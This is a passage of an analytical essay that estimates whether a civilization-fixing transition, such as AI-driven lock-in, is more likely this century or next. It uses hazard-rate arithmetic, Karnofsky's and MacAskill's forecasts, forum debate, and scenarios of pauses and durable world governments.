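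If the first large transition comes in the 22nd century, its exact date matters. People in the 2090s might be the best placed to influence a transition in 2105, but they would probably be too early for one in 2180. If neither century has a large transition, ordinary politics will close off some possibilities in each, and the 22nd matters slightly more because, as MacAskill argues, later people know more.

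The future may also become fixed piece by piece. If the 21st century removes about a third of the variance in the value of the future, as MacAskill estimates in an essay for Forethought, the 22nd century would have to remove more than half of the remaining variance to be more pivotal. If it removed a third of the remainder, that would be only 22% of the original variance.

In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill lists developments that could have very persistent effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, the first immortal beings and the widespread settlement of space. He thinks they are fairly likely within our lifetimes, but he isn't very confident. If they do happen, there is no reason to expect them all in the same century.

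### A constant chance every year

The simplest way to compare the dates is to assume that a final transition has the same chance, h, in every year that begins without one. After 2026, 74 years remain in this century, and the next has 100. The chances are

21st century: 1 − (1 − h)<sup>74</sup>

22nd century: (1 − h)<sup>74</sup> × (1 − (1 − h)<sup>100</sup>)

The second formula starts with the chance that the 21st century ends without a final transition, because a final transition can happen only once.

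| Chance per year | Before 2101 | From 2101 to 2200 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 16% | 71% |
| 0.35% | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| 2% | 78% | 19% | 3% |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The two centuries are equally likely to contain the final transition when its yearly chance is about 0.35%. Above that, the 21st century is more likely because it comes first. Below it, the 22nd is more likely, but only because it has 100 years, compared with the 74 left in the 21st. The 22nd can therefore never be more than about 1.35 times (100/74) as likely as the 21st. The 21st century's lead has no such limit. At 5% a year, it has a 98% chance and the 22nd has 2%.

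So someone can be confident that the final transition will come in the 22nd century only if they expect its yearly chance to rise rather than stay constant.

### If the chance rises or falls

The yearly chance of a final transition might well fall, because progress may slow if the current one-time surge in AI investment doesn't produce one. Suppose the chance is 2% a year until the end of 2050 and 0.2% a year after that. The 21st century then has a 44% chance of containing the transition, and the 22nd has only a 10% chance. If the yearly chance were constant and the 21st century still had a 44% chance, the 22nd would have about a 30% chance.

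If we reverse the order, so that the chance is 0.2% a year until the end of 2050 and 2% afterwards, the 21st century has a 65% chance and the 22nd has 30%. A rising chance therefore doesn't favour the later century unless it rises late. In this example, the jump would have to come in about 2075 for the 22nd century to be as likely as the 21st.

People disagree about whether superintelligence is more likely to arrive soon or in later centuries. In the discussion of Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), one commenter saw no good reason to expect it in the near future, partly because current machine learning is so inefficient. Someone replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive during decades of fast progress than centuries later. The reply seems stronger because inefficient methods haven't prevented fast progress so far, though it assumes that we are living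 in the decades of fast progress.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive also imply a chance that it arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already. Karnofsky's 2021 figures imply about 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then until 2060, and 1% a year for the rest of the century. He expected the danger, or the opportunity, to peak around the middle of the century. One forecast he drew on was based almost entirely on how long and how hard people had tried to build such AI. It gave 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, so its yearly chance falls from about 0.55% to 0.2%.

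All of these numbers concern the arrival of AI. The chance of a *final* transition also depends on what follows.

### Karnofsky's probabilities

In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky says that if AI that automates science arrives this century, there is at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for humans as we know them, and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. The overall chances are these figures multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives this century, which he put at about two in three.

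Cold Takes collected other estimates of that chance in 2021. A survey of AI researchers implied about 70% by 2100. The biological anchors method, which estimates when people will be able to afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest human tasks, gave about 80%.

| Forecast | AI arrives by 2100 | Most important for humans as we know them | Most important for the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
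| Past effort alone | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Karnofsky | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Survey of researchers | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Biological anchors | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Certain arrival | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Karnofsky himself summarized the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" as 15% to 30%, close to the 17% and 33% in his row. Because he says "at least", the last two columns are minimums. They also leave out final transitions unrelated to AI, such as extinction in an engineered pandemic.

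Only the galactic sense of "most important century" requires a final transition. Karnofsky's minimum figures imply a 17% chance that AI arrives this century and fixes the values of a galactic civilization before 2101, and a 50% chance that it arrives this century without fixing them by then. Most likely, then, AI transforms the world this century and the long-run future is still open in 2101.

If AI arrives, the minimum figures give a 25% chance of lock-in before 2101 and a 75% chance that the future is still open then. If only a third of those open futures become fixed between 2101 and 2200, lock-in is equally likely in each century, at 25%. Rapid progress since 2021 has made the two-in-three chance of AI arriving look low, but a higher chance would raise the odds for both centuries in the same proportion, so they would still tie.

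An earlier arrival of AI raises the chance of lock-in during the 21st century, because it leaves more years in which lock-in could follow. Suppose AI arrives in 2060 and we spread Karnofsky's 25% evenly over the century's remaining 40 years, which gives a chance of about 0.7% a year. If that rate continues, the chance of lock-in during the 22nd century is 38%, compared with 25% for the 21st. If AI instead arrives in 2035, the same rate gives the 21st century a 37% chance and the 22nd a 32% chance. The two centuries have equal chances if AI arrives in about 2043.

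The real chance of lock-in may not be spread evenly over time. It could be highest in the first few years, while one company or country has a large lead, which would make lock-in in the 21st century much more likely than in this example. Or lock-in could become likely only after people have solved difficult problems of AI design and built the necessary institutions, which would raise the chance that it happens in the 22nd.

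### The revolutions still to come

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in 2021 that Karnofsky tended to conflate the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century with the claim that this century is the most important. The first could be true without the second. If AI is as big as the industrial revolution, the commenter asked, how many more revolutions of that size might come before a stable galactic civilization? The commenter thought the answer could change the probability that this century is the most important by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, but would hardly change what people should do now.

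If ten revolutions fall in ten different centuries, and we have no reason to expect any one of them to matter more than the others, the century of AI has a one in ten chance of being the most important.

Karnofsky agreed that the claims were different and said he had given them separate probabilities. He thought the chance that this is literally the most important century was substantially lower than the chance of transformative AI, but still fairly high, mainly because AI could make many later revolutions happen this century. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he suggested that automated science could achieve what we think of as 100,000 years of progress in ten years, or even one.

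Another commenter similarly thought that later revolutions as important as AI were more likely than not, but that there was a good chance a large share of them would come in the same century. The commenter saw no good argument for a figure as low as 10%, and drew a comparison with the thousand years after the industrial revolution. Those years are likely to be the most important millennium, even if the industrial revolution turns out to be no more important than farming or AI, because so much of the remaining growth and technological change will probably happen in them.

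How well this works depends on how soon the next few revolutions come. Suppose AI arrives in 2050, nine equal revolutions follow, and each gap is half as long as the one before. If the first gap is 25 years, the next revolutions come in 2075 and 2087, and all ten, counting AI, happen before 2101. If the first gap is 40 years, the second revolution comes in 2090 and the third in 2110. The 21st century then has two of the ten and the 22nd has eight, so adding 15 years to the first gap moves most of the change into the 22nd century.

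Karnofsky's interview figure implies progress about 10,000 times as fast as usual, and at that rate even a 25-year gap would seem long. The measured speed-up at Anthropic is about twofold. It may be an early stage of something much larger, but we can't yet infer from it whether the gaps will be as short as Karnofsky's figure implies.

The first commenter still thought lock-in this century was less likely than Karnofsky did. They had seen no persuasive general argument for it, only arguments about particular cases, such as AI systems with explicitly programmed goals. They could also imagine humans losing their central place this century with a huge amount of progress still left for later centuries. Karnofsky accepted that they disagreed about lock-in and said he didn't want his whole case to depend on it. He later wrote on Cold Takes that his main treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy."

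The objection seems right about the phrase "most important century", and it matters more for this comparison than for Karnofsky's practical advice. A person can think AI safety is the most urgent problem and still expect the 22nd century to be more pivotal.

### Who gets the credit for a transition after 2100

If the final transition comes in the 22nd century, people in the 21st may still have shaped it. They might have written the laws enforced during it or trained the first version of the AI that carries it out.

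The same reasoning could imply that an earlier period mattered more than our own century. The forum commenter suggested that the best opportunities to influence transformative AI might have come in past periods such as the rise of the West, the world wars or the Cold War. Karnofsky repeated that actions so long before the transition had effects too chaotic to predict.

If a century deserves credit for a later transition only to the extent that its people could foresee and plan for it, then the 21st century deserves much of the credit for a transition soon after 2101 but very little for one late in the 22nd century. People in the 2090s could see a transition in 2105 coming. But a transition in 2180 is as far from 2026 as 2026 is from 1872. Nobody in 1872 could have worked out how to make AI go well, and we may be no better at planning for 2180.

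An institution built to last could be an exception. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) applies his idea of lock-in escape velocity to a world government. Suppose one takes over in 2090, with a 10% chance of failing in its first ten years, a 5% chance in the next twenty, and so on, with the chance halving as the period doubles. Its chance of lasting forever is then 81% at its founding, 90% if it survives until 2100, and about 98% if it survives until 2160.

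If a government with an 81% chance of permanent rule came to power in 2090, most of the narrowing of possible futures would happen that year. The 21st century would therefore be more pivotal than the 22nd, even though the lock-in would be incomplete when the 21st century ended. A historian in 2300 might still say that the government became permanent in the 22nd century.

### What a slowdown would change

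Governments or companies could also choose to delay the transition. If its chance is otherwise a constant 1% a year, a ten-year pause that cut the chance to zero would lower the probability of a transition in the 21st century from 52% to 47% and raise the probability for the 22nd from 30% to 33%. A pause would have to last about 25 years to make the two equal. The pauses people usually discuss last months or a few years, so they would barely affect which century has the transition unless it was due shortly before 2101.

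A long slowdown would shift more of the probability to the 22nd century than a short pause would. If regulation halved the yearly chance of the transition to 0.5% for the rest of this century, and it then returned to 1%, the transition would have a 31% chance of happening in the 21st century and a 44% chance of happening in the 22nd. Countries would have to cooperate for 74 years to sustain the slowdown.

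A successful delay would also make the two measures of importance diverge. The 21st century would not be very pivotal, because it would close off few possibilities. Yet the people who arranged the delay might be among the most influential in history, if those who later made the decision understood it far better. It might be best for the 21st century to be less pivotal than the 22nd.

Waiting also carries risks. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% per century from causes other than AI, or roughly 0.7% per decade. If AI safety were the only consideration, a ten-year delay would be worth that risk if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve if researchers use the time well. But other technology would also develop during the delay, including tools for surveillance and persuasion.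 Even violent attempts to remake a society's values have tended to fade after a generation or two, but these tools might make the next attempt last.
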